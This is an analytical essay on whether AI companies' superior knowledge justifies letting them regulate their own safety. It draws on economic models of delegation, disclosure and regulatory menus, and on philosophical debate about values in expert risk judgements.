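# Information asymmetry and the expertise argument for industry self-regulation of AI safety

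## The expertise argument and the knowledge gaps behind it

In industry self-regulation, companies write, monitor or enforce the rules that bind them, alone or through a body they fund. Lawyers, advertisers and stockbrokers have long made some of their own rules. The United States relies heavily on self-regulation for the safety of artificial intelligence. The government has largely trusted the technology industry to police itself, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

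The usual defence of industry self-regulation is that AI companies know more about their models than regulators do. A company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) knows how it trained a model, what it found in testing and which problems it has not fixed. A government official usually knows little of this. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other does not. The expertise argument concludes that insiders should set the rules, because good rules require knowledge that insiders have and regulators lack.

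### From private codes to public rules

The word "self-regulation" covers arrangements with very different levels of government involvement. In the most private arrangement, one company publishes a policy and checks its own compliance. In a slightly less private one, several companies agree on a code of conduct that any of them may later abandon. Next come self-regulatory organisations (SROs), private bodies that make and enforce rules for an industry. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, describes the stronger kind, which audits its members and can punish them through their membership, certification or market access.

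A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can stand alone or work under a government agency. US brokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Co-regulation gives the state a larger role, with public law setting the goals and private bodies writing or checking the detailed rules. In the most public arrangement, a government agency does the work itself. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

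It matters which form of self-regulation someone is defending. In 2026 City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, recommended self-regulation for AI, but Congress would give the body it described oversight and enforcement powers, which makes the proposal very different from a voluntary code.

Regulatory capture means steering a regulator or a rule towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. It can occur at any point between self-regulation and government regulation. An industry can capture an agency that has full legal powers, and a private body can in principle write rules that impose high costs on its members, so knowing who wrote a rule is not enough to tell whose interests it serves.

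### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the expertise argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Good safety rules require detailed technical knowledge of the systems they govern.
2. The companies that build those systems have the knowledge.
3. Regulators lack it and cannot acquire it in time.
4. Companies have sufficient reason to use their knowledge for the public's benefit.
5. So companies should write the rules.

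Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the expertise argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible," he said, and "There's no one in the government who could get it right"; Futurism quoted both lines. Schmidt wanted the existing companies to define the "reasonable boundaries" instead. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported that in the same interview he also wanted the leading companies to promise one another to avoid "a race to the bottom". Schmidt had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which issued its final report to the US government in March 2021, so the government had at least once obtained an insider's expertise by requesting it.

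Jade Leung made an earlier and fuller case in a 2018 talk, transcribed as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). Leung argued that states are ill-equipped to lead in the formative stages of AI governance, that private AI labs are better placed, and that labs have, or can have, incentives to lead in a way that benefits the public. Governments, Leung said, are "not the most technology-literate institutions", so they tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late. Labs have experts in-house and see new results as they arrive. Leung also cited two precedents. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening their customers' orders for malicious purposes, and a couple of years later the practice became US policy. IBM and the encryption company RSA Security did much of the early work on encryption products, and much of that work ended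 up in American standards.

Leung drew a weaker conclusion than Schmidt, arguing that labs should lead but cannot pass laws, and that outside groups are often needed to check that companies comply.

The *City Journal* piece returned to the stronger claim eight years after Leung's talk. It stated that nobody in government "can or should" try to answer the question of what it is possible to regulate and how. Officials' lack of knowledge might show that they cannot write good rules today, but it does not show that they should not learn how.

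### Why the fourth premise is about motives

Expertise cannot establish the fourth premise, because that premise concerns what companies will do with what they know, while the first three concern who knows what. Suppose a company understands its model perfectly, including a dangerous flaw that would be expensive to fix. Its expertise could help it write an excellent rule about that flaw, or a rule that sounds strict but does not cover it.

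Schmidt partly concedes the problem by proposing an agreement against a race to the bottom. Such an agreement is useful only if each company, acting alone, has some incentive to lower its standards. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that "unilateral commitments" made little sense given what its competitors were doing.

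Leung assumed that companies care about profit and argued that this can lead them to act in the public interest. Badly designed regulation is costly to companies, as biotechnology firms learned from blanket bans and export controls, so a prudent company will do in advance roughly what a public-spirited regulator would have demanded. Companies also have reason to respect public opinion, because they lose customers and staff when they offend it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all just faced such a backlash. Finally, companies need functioning markets and stable societies, so they have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

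These incentives are real, but two of them depend on what outsiders know. The threat of regulation disciplines a company only if regulators can tell good conduct from the appearance of it. If they are as ignorant as the third premise claims, a company can satisfy them with the appearance. Public anger has the same limit, since the public reacts only to what it finds out. The more ignorant we assume outsiders are, the less these two incentives can support the claim about motives. The stake in avoiding catastrophe does not depend on outsiders' knowledge, but competition weakens it because a company that takes a risk keeps most of the gain and shares the danger with everyone else.

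Leung conceded much of this when answering questions, saying that some companies do not care about safety and ethics and "can get away with it", and that recourse against a lab that goes wrong was "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve".

The best reply to the charge that companies are self-interested is that governments have motives too. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute the findings of the federal office that tests AI models. If the alternative to self-regulation is a politicised agency, showing that companies are self-interested is not enough to reject self-regulation. Someone still has to compare the two case by case, and saying that companies understand the technology is no substitute for that comparison.

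Supporters of self-regulation also claim advantages that have little to do with who knows more. One is speed, since an industry body can change a rule in weeks while a legislature may need years. Another is flexibility, because technical definitions go out of date and a private rulebook is easier to amend than a statute. Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, warns that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Companies may also comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, which saves on enforcement. Leung added that large companies already operate across borders and states mostly do not. These advantages could exist even if regulators were as expert as anyone in the industry. They would then be a reason to let companies draft and update the details, but not much of a reason to let them choose the goals.

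### Three gaps that need three different cures

Schmidt's "non-industry person" could be ignorant for three different reasons. An agency may have too few people who would understand the facts if they saw them, which is a gap in skill that hiring fixes. The facts may exist only inside the company, where even the best engineer in government cannot see them, which is a gap in access that disclosure fixes. Or nobody inside or outside the company may know the facts, and only research can fix that shared ignorance.

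All three gaps appear in the work of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the US government to know more about AI. IFP describes a "significant information asymmetry between industry and government" and attributes it partly to competition, which leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models secret (the access gap). It adds that public knowledge about the models tends to circulate among specialists rather than federal agencies, which have too few experts to brief policymakers often or in depth (the skill gap). IFP also calls testing models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off) and for resistance to deliberate attack an open research problem, which means the companies have not solved it either.

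Closing one knowledge gap can leave the others open. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. IFP reports that weeks later, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against such attacks still did not have access to it. Hiring more engineers would not have given the agency access. Conversely, a company can hand over a thousand pages of test results to an office where nobody is free to read them.

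*We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, a 2023 opinion piece by the international policy director of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center that appeared on Today in the Markets, made both points against Schmidt. It argued that lawmakers regulate farming and the prescribing of medicine without being experts in either, and that people would laugh if the head of JPMorgan told Congress that finance was too complex for it and that banks should set their own rules on money laundering. On this view, the problem Schmidt had identified was a monopoly on proprietary information, and the answer was to break it. The comparison with banks and medicine works well for skill and access, but less well where the science is unsettled, because the state can draw on a large body of public research about drugs and much less about frontier models.

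The strongest objection to the premise that companies have the knowledge is that, on some questions, nobody does. Leung told her 2018 audience that "we don't really know how safe is safe", and she included everyone in that "we". Companies are better placed to find out, since they hold the models, the computing power and many of the researchers, but a company that writes a rule before finding out is guessing too. Research can't settle part of Leung's question, which is how much danger people ought to accept.

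*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) offers the most serious defence of the premise that regulators cannot catch up, though it rejects the conclusion that industry should regulate itself. It argues that legislatures and agencies "cannot possibly gather the vast, localized, dynamic information" that finely tuned rules would need. The point goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place and never reaches a central authority. Dickinson adds that rule-making has become so laden with procedure that agencies avoid it, and old rules stay in force after the technology has moved on, a problem lawyers call ossification. On this account, hiring would not be enough, because even a brilliantly staffed agency would write rules that go out of date.

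Dickinson, however, would leave AI to the courts rather than let the companies write the rules. He expects large technology companies to shape any AI-specific law in their own favour. Courts can instead apply the ordinary law of fraud, contract and negligence to each case. One can therefore accept the expertise argument's claims about regulators' ignorance and still reject self-regulation. Hayek's point also applies to the companies. Like regulators, developers lack much of the knowledge about how an AI system behaves, because it is scattered among the hospitals, schools and banks that use it.

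### Government staff and pay

The skill gap is the easiest of the three to measure, and in the United States it is large. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. (In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. IFP estimates that a bare-bones office would need $26 million a year, and that an office able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI said in a 2026 job advertisement that it had over 100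 technical staff.

Pay explains part of the difficulty. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026, according to the US nuclear regulator's published table (NRC, 2026). Senior scientific posts can reach $228,000 under OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), and the top executive rate in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) is $253,100. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at more than $500,000. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). The $84 million that IFP wants for all of CAISI would cover stock-based pay for 56 OpenAI employees at that average.

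No government is going to match those sums, but it may not have to in order to recruit experts. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Leung is now chief technology officer of the British institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The US government's Tech Force places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, in cohorts of 1,000. The America First Policy Institute reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month after it was announced.

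The shortage is also partly a political choice. The government fired technologists in 2025. At a hearing that PYMNTS covered, members of Congress raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed cut of $325 million to CAISI's parent agency. In April 2026, the White House removed a new CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, had told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The claim that regulators cannot acquire the knowledge in time is hard to assess when the government has been letting go of the people who had it.

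An agency that hires AI experts may take on the industry's outlook along with their skills, because most people who understand frontier AI work for the companies or recently did. The America First Policy Institute counts divestment rules, which make officials sell their shares in companies their work affects, among the obstacles to recruitment. The rules are certainly an obstacle for an engineer with a few million dollars of OpenAI stock, but they also prevent that engineer from helping to write a rule that would change the stock's value while still owning it.

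## When should a less informed authority let a biased expert decide?

An AI company knows things a regulator needs to know, but it also has a reason to want lenient rules. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s with small mathematical models, in which an authority must make a decision and an expert knows more about it but would prefer a somewhat different outcome. In these models, the authority often does better by letting the expert decide than by deciding in ignorance or on the expert's advice. This holds only if the expert's interests are close enough to the public's, and the authority does better still if it first limits what the expert may choose.

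### One rule and four ways to set it

Suppose an authority must set the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The ideal strictness, t, depends on technical facts. The authority knows only that t is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. The regulated company knows t exactly, but it bears the cost of complying and wants a rule laxer than t by a fixed amount b, its bias. If t is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the company wants a rule of 0.5.

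The public's loss is the squared distance between the rule and t, so an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1, and a rule that is too strict causes the same loss as one that is too lax by the same amount. The company's loss is the squared distance between the rule and t − b. Suppose for now that the authority knows b. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) analyses the same model with the bias reversed, so that the expert wants a higher number than the decision-maker does.

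An authority that decides alone does best by choosing 0.5, the middle of the scale, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Full delegation means handing the decision to the company. The rule is then always t − b, which misses the ideal by exactly b, so the loss is b². That is 0.010 when b is 0.1 and 0.090 when b is 0.3. (When t is very low the company picks a rule below 0, which the model allows. A scale that stopped at 0 would itself act as a weak minimum.)

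The authority could also ask the company for advice and keep the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this arrangement when the expert's statements have no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can check them, which economists call cheap talk. The company cannot credibly report t exactly. If the authority believed such reports, the company would report t − b instead of t. The authority would anticipate this and add b back, so the company would report a still lower number, and so on. The company can credibly say only which of several broad ranges t lies in.

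When b is 0.1, the company reports whether t is below or above 0.7, and the authority sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A company whose t is exactly 0.7 wants a rule of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. Companies on either side of 0.7 strictly prefer to tell the truth. The average loss is 0.031. In general, the largest possible number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, and the average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. When b is 0.3, N is 1, so the company can't give the authority any information it should believe, and the loss is the same as if the company had said nothing.

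Finally, the authority can set a minimum, m, and let the company choose any rule at or above it. The company would prefer a rule below m whenever t is less than m + b, so in those cases it chooses m. If the company chooses m, the authority knows that t lies between 0 and m + b, and its best guess is the midpoint, (m + b)/2. The best minimum equals that guess, which gives m = b. The rule is then b whenever t is below 2b, and t − b otherwise, and the average loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

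| Arrangement | Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority decides uninformed | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Company advises, authority decides | 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Company decides freely | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Company decides above a minimum of b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

### How much discretion to give

The figures for b = 0.1 support the expertise argument. Letting a mildly biased company write the rule cuts the public's loss by almost nine-tenths compared with deciding in ignorance, and to about a third of the loss under advice. Delegation beats advice whenever advice has any value. If the company can distinguish even two ranges, the second part of the advice formula is at least b², which is the whole loss under delegation, and the first part adds to it. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded more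 generally that an authority should prefer delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to its own uncertainty. Advice leaves the rule right on average but loses most of the detail, and when the bias is small, losing that detail harms the public more than the bias would.

Free delegation beats an uninformed decision by the authority only while b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. A company with b at 0.3 knows t perfectly but still writes worse rules, on average, than an authority that doesn't know t and picks the middle.

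A public minimum improves on free delegation at every positive value of b, by 13 per cent when b is 0.1 and by 40 per cent when it is 0.3. When t is below b, however, the minimum forces a stricter rule than even the public would want. The minimum also restricts the company more often as b grows, binding in a fifth of cases when b is 0.1 and in three-fifths when it is 0.3. Delegation above a minimum still beats an uninformed decision until b reaches 0.5, where the two coincide.

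According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the economist Bengt Holmström introduced this delegation problem in 1977 and proved that the best form of discretion in this setting is a range with a limit at one end. Goltsman and colleagues extended the proof to procedures that involve chance, so a lottery over rules does no better. When b exceeds 0.5, the authority does best to impose a single rule and ignore the company. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) studied a much wider class of cases and found that a simple range remains optimal when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned.

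The formula for the minimum contains b but not t, so an authority can set the minimum well without understanding the technology, provided it understands what the company wants. The expertise argument concludes that companies should write the rules, which is too broad even on the argument's own premises. In this model, companies should write only the part of the rules above a minimum that somebody else has chosen, which is roughly how the US brokers' self-regulator works under the SEC.

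Delegation also requires the authority to leave the company's decision alone. Suppose b is 0.1 and the company sets the rule at 0.5. The authority can infer that t is 0.6 and will want to raise the rule to 0.6. A company that expects this will no longer choose t − b. Its proposal then serves only as advice, and the loss is 0.031 instead of 0.010. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, observe that the power to transfer authority is rarely absolute in practice. A legislature, for example, can always amend a law that delegates. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the authority worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A minimum fixed in advance avoids this problem because it excludes the same rules whatever the company proposes, so the company can't get around it by changing its proposal.

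### Evidence that the authority can check

Everything so far assumes that outsiders cannot verify the company's statements, but a company can often provide evidence, such as test results that an outsider can reproduce. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 each considered an informed party that can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

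With this change, the authority can learn t even when b = 0.3, where advice was worthless. If the authority at first responds to silence with a rule of 0.5, every company with t below 0.5 would rather show its evidence and get a rule of t than accept the stricter 0.5. Only companies with t above 0.5 stay silent, so the authority raises its response to silence to 0.75. Companies between 0.5 and 0.75 then do better by showing their evidence too. The process continues until silence brings the strictest rule on the scale and every company discloses. The authority then sets the rule at t without delegating, and the public's loss is zero regardless of the size of the bias.

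Real disclosure falls short of this when the authority lacks the skill to check what it receives or does not know whether the evidence exists. A company that has never tested its model for hidden backdoors can truthfully say that it has nothing to show, and one that fears the result can decide not to run the test, so silence no longer implies bad news. An authority can partly fix this by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. If it can require both, the third premise of the expertise argument, that regulators cannot acquire the knowledge in time, is much weaker, because the regulator can get the knowledge from the company.

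### Rival experts and paid experts

An authority that can't check evidence may still be able to learn more by consulting two experts with opposing biases. In an earlier paper from 2001, Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two informed experts in turn. They found that consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better than by consulting only the less biased one.

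Two frontier AI companies usually lean the same way on rules that would cost them both money, so their agreement that a rule is too strict is weak evidence that it is. An insurer that would pay for an accident, or a hospital that depends on the model, can give a more useful second opinion even if it knows less. More competition among companies does not solve the problem and can make it worse. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) describes a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, and added competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them. As a result, the regulator approves fewer beneficial innovations.

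A neutral mediator can also help, even one with no knowledge of its own. Goltsman and colleagues considered a mediator who hears the company's report in private and recommends a rule that the authority is free to reject. The best mediator sometimes randomises its recommendation, which gives the company less reason to distort its report. Mediation does better than any finite series of direct talks when b is between 1/8 and 1/2, but two rounds of talks do just as well when b is below 1/8.

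Alternatively, the authority could pay the expert to be honest. The expertise argument also appears in management theory, as what Krishna and Morgan call the "delegation principle", which says that decisions should rest with the people who have the relevant information. They point out that this assumes those people share the organisation's objectives. Payments can align the two sides' objectives, and Krishna and Morgan show that a suitable payment schedule makes the expert report the truth in every case. They also show that paying for complete honesty is never the best policy, because it costs more than it is worth. The best contract pays for the truth for some values of t and pays nothing for the rest, where the expert gives only vague information.

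### Menus of rules

Payments and penalties can also lead companies to reveal what they know about themselves. In a classic 1982 analysis, David Baron and Roger Myerson considered a regulator that sets prices for a monopolist without knowing its costs. The regulator offers a schedule that pairs each price with a subsidy, designed so that a firm does best by picking the pair meant for its true cost and reveals that cost through its choice. In return, a low-cost firm keeps some extra profit that a fully informed regulator would not have allowed.

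In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied this way of thinking to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He stresses that developers know how little the regulator can observe of their costs, motives and daily conduct, and that they behave strategically. He reports working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because the legal risk wasn't worth it, even though the algorithms chose more on merit than people did. He proposes a menu of regulatory tracks instead of one set of duties for everyone.

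Some invented numbers show how such a menu could work. On the audit track, a company pays $2 million to open its systems to an auditor, plus a $50 million fine if the auditor finds a danger it concealed. On the liability track there is no audit, but the company pays for all the harm it causes, which comes to an expected $5 million for a safe company and $20 million for a risky one. The safe company chooses the audit. If the auditor finds half of all concealed dangers, the audit track costs the risky company an expected $27 million, so it chooses liability, and the regulator can tell that it is risky. But if the auditor finds only a fifth of them, the audit track costs the risky company an expected $12 million, and both companies choose it. The menu stops working once the auditor's success rate falls below 36 per cent, so a regulator that uses menus because it lacks expertise still needs a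 skilled auditor.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a menu of licences can separate compliant from non-compliant AI providers. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which sets the maximum price the provider may charge based on its model's test performance. The menu works if all compliant providers, and only they, can expect to recover the fee. The researchers proved that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant and a technical condition on borderline cases holds.

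Many reasonable rules don't meet that condition. Suppose a rule requires at least 70 per cent accuracy for each of two groups of patients. One model scores 90 per cent on the first group and 60 on the second, and another model does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each patient to one of the two at random scores 75 per cent on both groups and passes without improving either model. Singh and colleagues note that checklists of several requirements typically have this weakness.

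Menus also reveal only what a company believes. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe will choose the track designed for safe companies. Guerreiro and colleagues model this possibility by assuming that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems will do to others. They find that charging developers for the damage that actually occurs does not fully correct their incentives, because optimistic developers expect to owe little. Their solution leaves the decision with the regulator, which either approves a system at once or requires a trial on a set number of users. After the trial, the regulator permits full release or orders withdrawal. In the model, the trial's results are public, so the regulator learns as much from them as the company does.

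### What happens to knowledge after delegation

The basic model assumes that the company already knows everything and the authority never learns anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, instead let both sides choose how much effort to spend on becoming informed. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. An authority that can legally reject a proposal but knows nothing about the subject will approve whatever the expert suggests, for fear of picking something worse, so the expert has real authority. The legal right to decide therefore gives an agency little control if it has no time to study the proposals it approves.

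Delegation changes how much each side learns. An authority that keeps the decision can use whatever it learns, because it can overrule the company. After delegation, its knowledge matters only when the company has learned nothing and is willing to take a suggestion, so the authority puts less effort into learning. The company puts in more, because nobody can overrule it. Suppose that each side's favourite option is worth 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and that learning the facts with probability p costs 0.75p². If the authority keeps the decision, it learns the facts with probability 0.57 and the company with probability 0.29. After delegation, the two figures swap. The authority's average payoff, after subtracting the cost of its research, falls from 0.39 to 0.35.

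A government that delegates because it lacks knowledge has less reason to acquire it. Self-regulation that began because regulators knew too little may, ten years later, be part of the reason they still know too little. The government also finds it harder to take the decision back if the company turns out to be more biased than it seemed.

A company that will have a say in the rule, though, has more reason to do the research. This counts in favour of delegation, especially where nobody yet knows how dangerous a system is. Aghion and Tirole add that when interests differ widely, an expert may withhold information that would help the authority investigate, for fear of being overruled. Giving the expert the decision removes that fear.

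Ball and Gao asked how an authority should design discretion for an expert who must first spend effort to learn the facts. If the bias is small, the authority should set a limit and also forbid the intermediate choices an uninformed expert would make, so that staying uninformed leaves the expert worse off. Under certain conditions the authority even prefers a slightly biased expert to an unbiased one, because the choice a biased expert would favour when uninformed differs from the public's, and forbidding it harms the authority less.

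An authority might also gain from an expert who knows less. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that if the authority can restrict how precise the expert's information is, advice can beat delegation even when their interests are close, which reverses Dessein's result. An expert with less precise information has less room to distort a report. This hardly applies to a company that builds and tests its own models, but it could matter for outside testers, because an agency can define what they examine.

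### When nobody outside knows the bias

In the basic model, the company knows t perfectly, but no AI company has perfect knowledge of the dangers of its newest system. If the company has only an estimate, the loss under delegation is b² plus the uncertainty remaining in that estimate. If its research removes half of the uncertainty, free delegation is better than deciding without the company's information only while b is below 0.20, instead of 0.29. The public should therefore tolerate less bias when the company is also uncertain.

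A more serious omission is that the public does not know b and cannot infer it from the rules the company writes. A rule of 0.4 might come from a mildly biased company with a fairly safe technology (t at 0.5, b at 0.1) or from a strongly biased one with a dangerous technology (t at 0.7, b at 0.3). Asking the company produces only more cheap talk, since any company that wants discretion will say its interests are close to the public's.

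Suppose the authority thinks that b is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal chance. Free delegation then has an expected loss of 0.085, slightly worse than deciding in ignorance, even though the average bias of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.29. This is because squaring the loss gives the larger bias more weight. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, studied this problem for an authority that cannot use payments or fines. If losses rise at least as steeply as the square of the error, the authority should offer every company the same range with one common limit. If they rise less steeply, it can help to let companies choose between a range of moderate rules and a wider set that has a gap in the middle. The less biased companies pick the set with the gap.

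With squared losses and those two possible biases, the best common minimum is 0.29, which lowers the expected loss to 0.047. It is higher than the average bias because setting the minimum too low for the more biased company increases the loss more than setting it too high for the less biased one.

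## Why agreement on the facts does not settle the standard

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a new AI model. Everyone has the same information, and every expert inside and outside the company agrees that the release carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident. The company would gain $1 billion from the release, and society as a whole, including the company, would gain $3 billion. An accident would do $500 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $20 billion.

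The company releases the model because its gain of $1 billion exceeds its expected loss of $0.2 billion. For society, the expected loss of $5 billion exceeds the gain of $3 billion, so the model should not be released. Release is worthwhile only when the risk is below the gain divided by the loss if the harm occurs, which is 5 per cent for the company and 0.6 per cent for society. Their interests conflict over every model whose risk falls between those figures, and better measurement won't help unless it moves the estimate out of that range. The delegation model assumed that the company had a bias, whereas here the bias comes from who collects the gains and who bears the losses.

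Society's 0.6 per cent threshold also depends on a value judgement. Suppose the $500 billion in harm consists of $100 billion in damaged property and 40,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each. At $4 million per death, the harm would be $260 billion and the threshold 1.15 per cent, so society would release the model too. An engineer can estimate the number of deaths but has no special authority on how to value them. Some people would reject the whole calculation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act treats various impacts on fundamental rights as unacceptable however unlikely they are, even though a severe but very improbable harm has a low expected cost.

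### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can keep such judgements out of their work. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not asked for more certainty.

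In the release example, the company can act on the hypothesis that there will be no accident once it is 95 per cent sure, but society needs to be 99.4 per cent sure. Both are 99 per cent sure, which is enough for the company but not for society.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) finds the same problem at earlier stages of research, before anyone states a conclusion. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years, and regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 reading disagreed so often that they classified the slides by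 majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

Even an honest pathologist can make the rules too weak by calling every doubtful growth harmless, which misses some cancers, or too strict by calling every doubtful growth a cancer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because livers from the two higher-dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning.

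Interpreting the results required another judgement. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but with 50 animals in each group, the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point. One could conclude that the dose was safe or that the study was too small. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not. Douglas does not defend wishful thinking, and accepts that values matter little where there is almost no chance of error. Better knowledge therefore leaves experts with fewer such judgements, but it would not resolve the release example, where nobody doubts the size of the risk.

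*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning. Researchers can wrongly conclude that people's life outcomes are unpredictable when models predict them badly in a contest, which could deprive people of useful policies. If researchers instead wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, governments may trust algorithms that don't work.

Research cannot always remove the doubt. In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) used "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One example was whether a radiation dose close to the public limit at the time raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. A direct experiment would need about 8 billion mice to answer this with 95 per cent confidence. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers had put it at around one in ten million per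 reactor per year, but nobody could check that estimate without running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. This difference matters for AI because companies may soon be able to measure some risks that they can only guess at now. But Weinberg's category also included questions about what is valuable, and better instruments will not make those scientific. His example was the supersonic airliner. Scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, and formal hearings with opposing experts might clarify the disputed effect of the exhaust on the ozone layer, but whether to build the aircraft was a political question.

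### Jeffrey's reply and what happens when the expert writes the rule

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose that tests leave a small chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. A doctor wants to vaccinate children with it, and a vet wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. The risk might be acceptable for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" can be right for both. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

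Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent accepts the hypothesis that it is 1 per cent, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he considered this one of the weightiest objections to his view and conceded that the difficulties "may be fatal". Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) leaves open whether the philosophical debate has ended, and holds that society cannot avoid considering values when uncertainty limits its ability to compare policies.

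Even if Jeffrey was right, his reply works only while the expert advises and somebody else decides. In the release example, the company would report a risk of 1 per cent, and a public authority would refuse the release because its threshold is 0.6 per cent. If the company also writes the rule, it can measure the risk honestly, report 1 per cent and permit every release with a risk below 5 per cent. It has done everything Jeffrey asks of a scientist, and the public still gets a rule it would reject. Jeffrey's position is therefore a problem for the expertise argument, because if experts' proper job is to supply probabilities, their expertise gives them no claim to choose the threshold.

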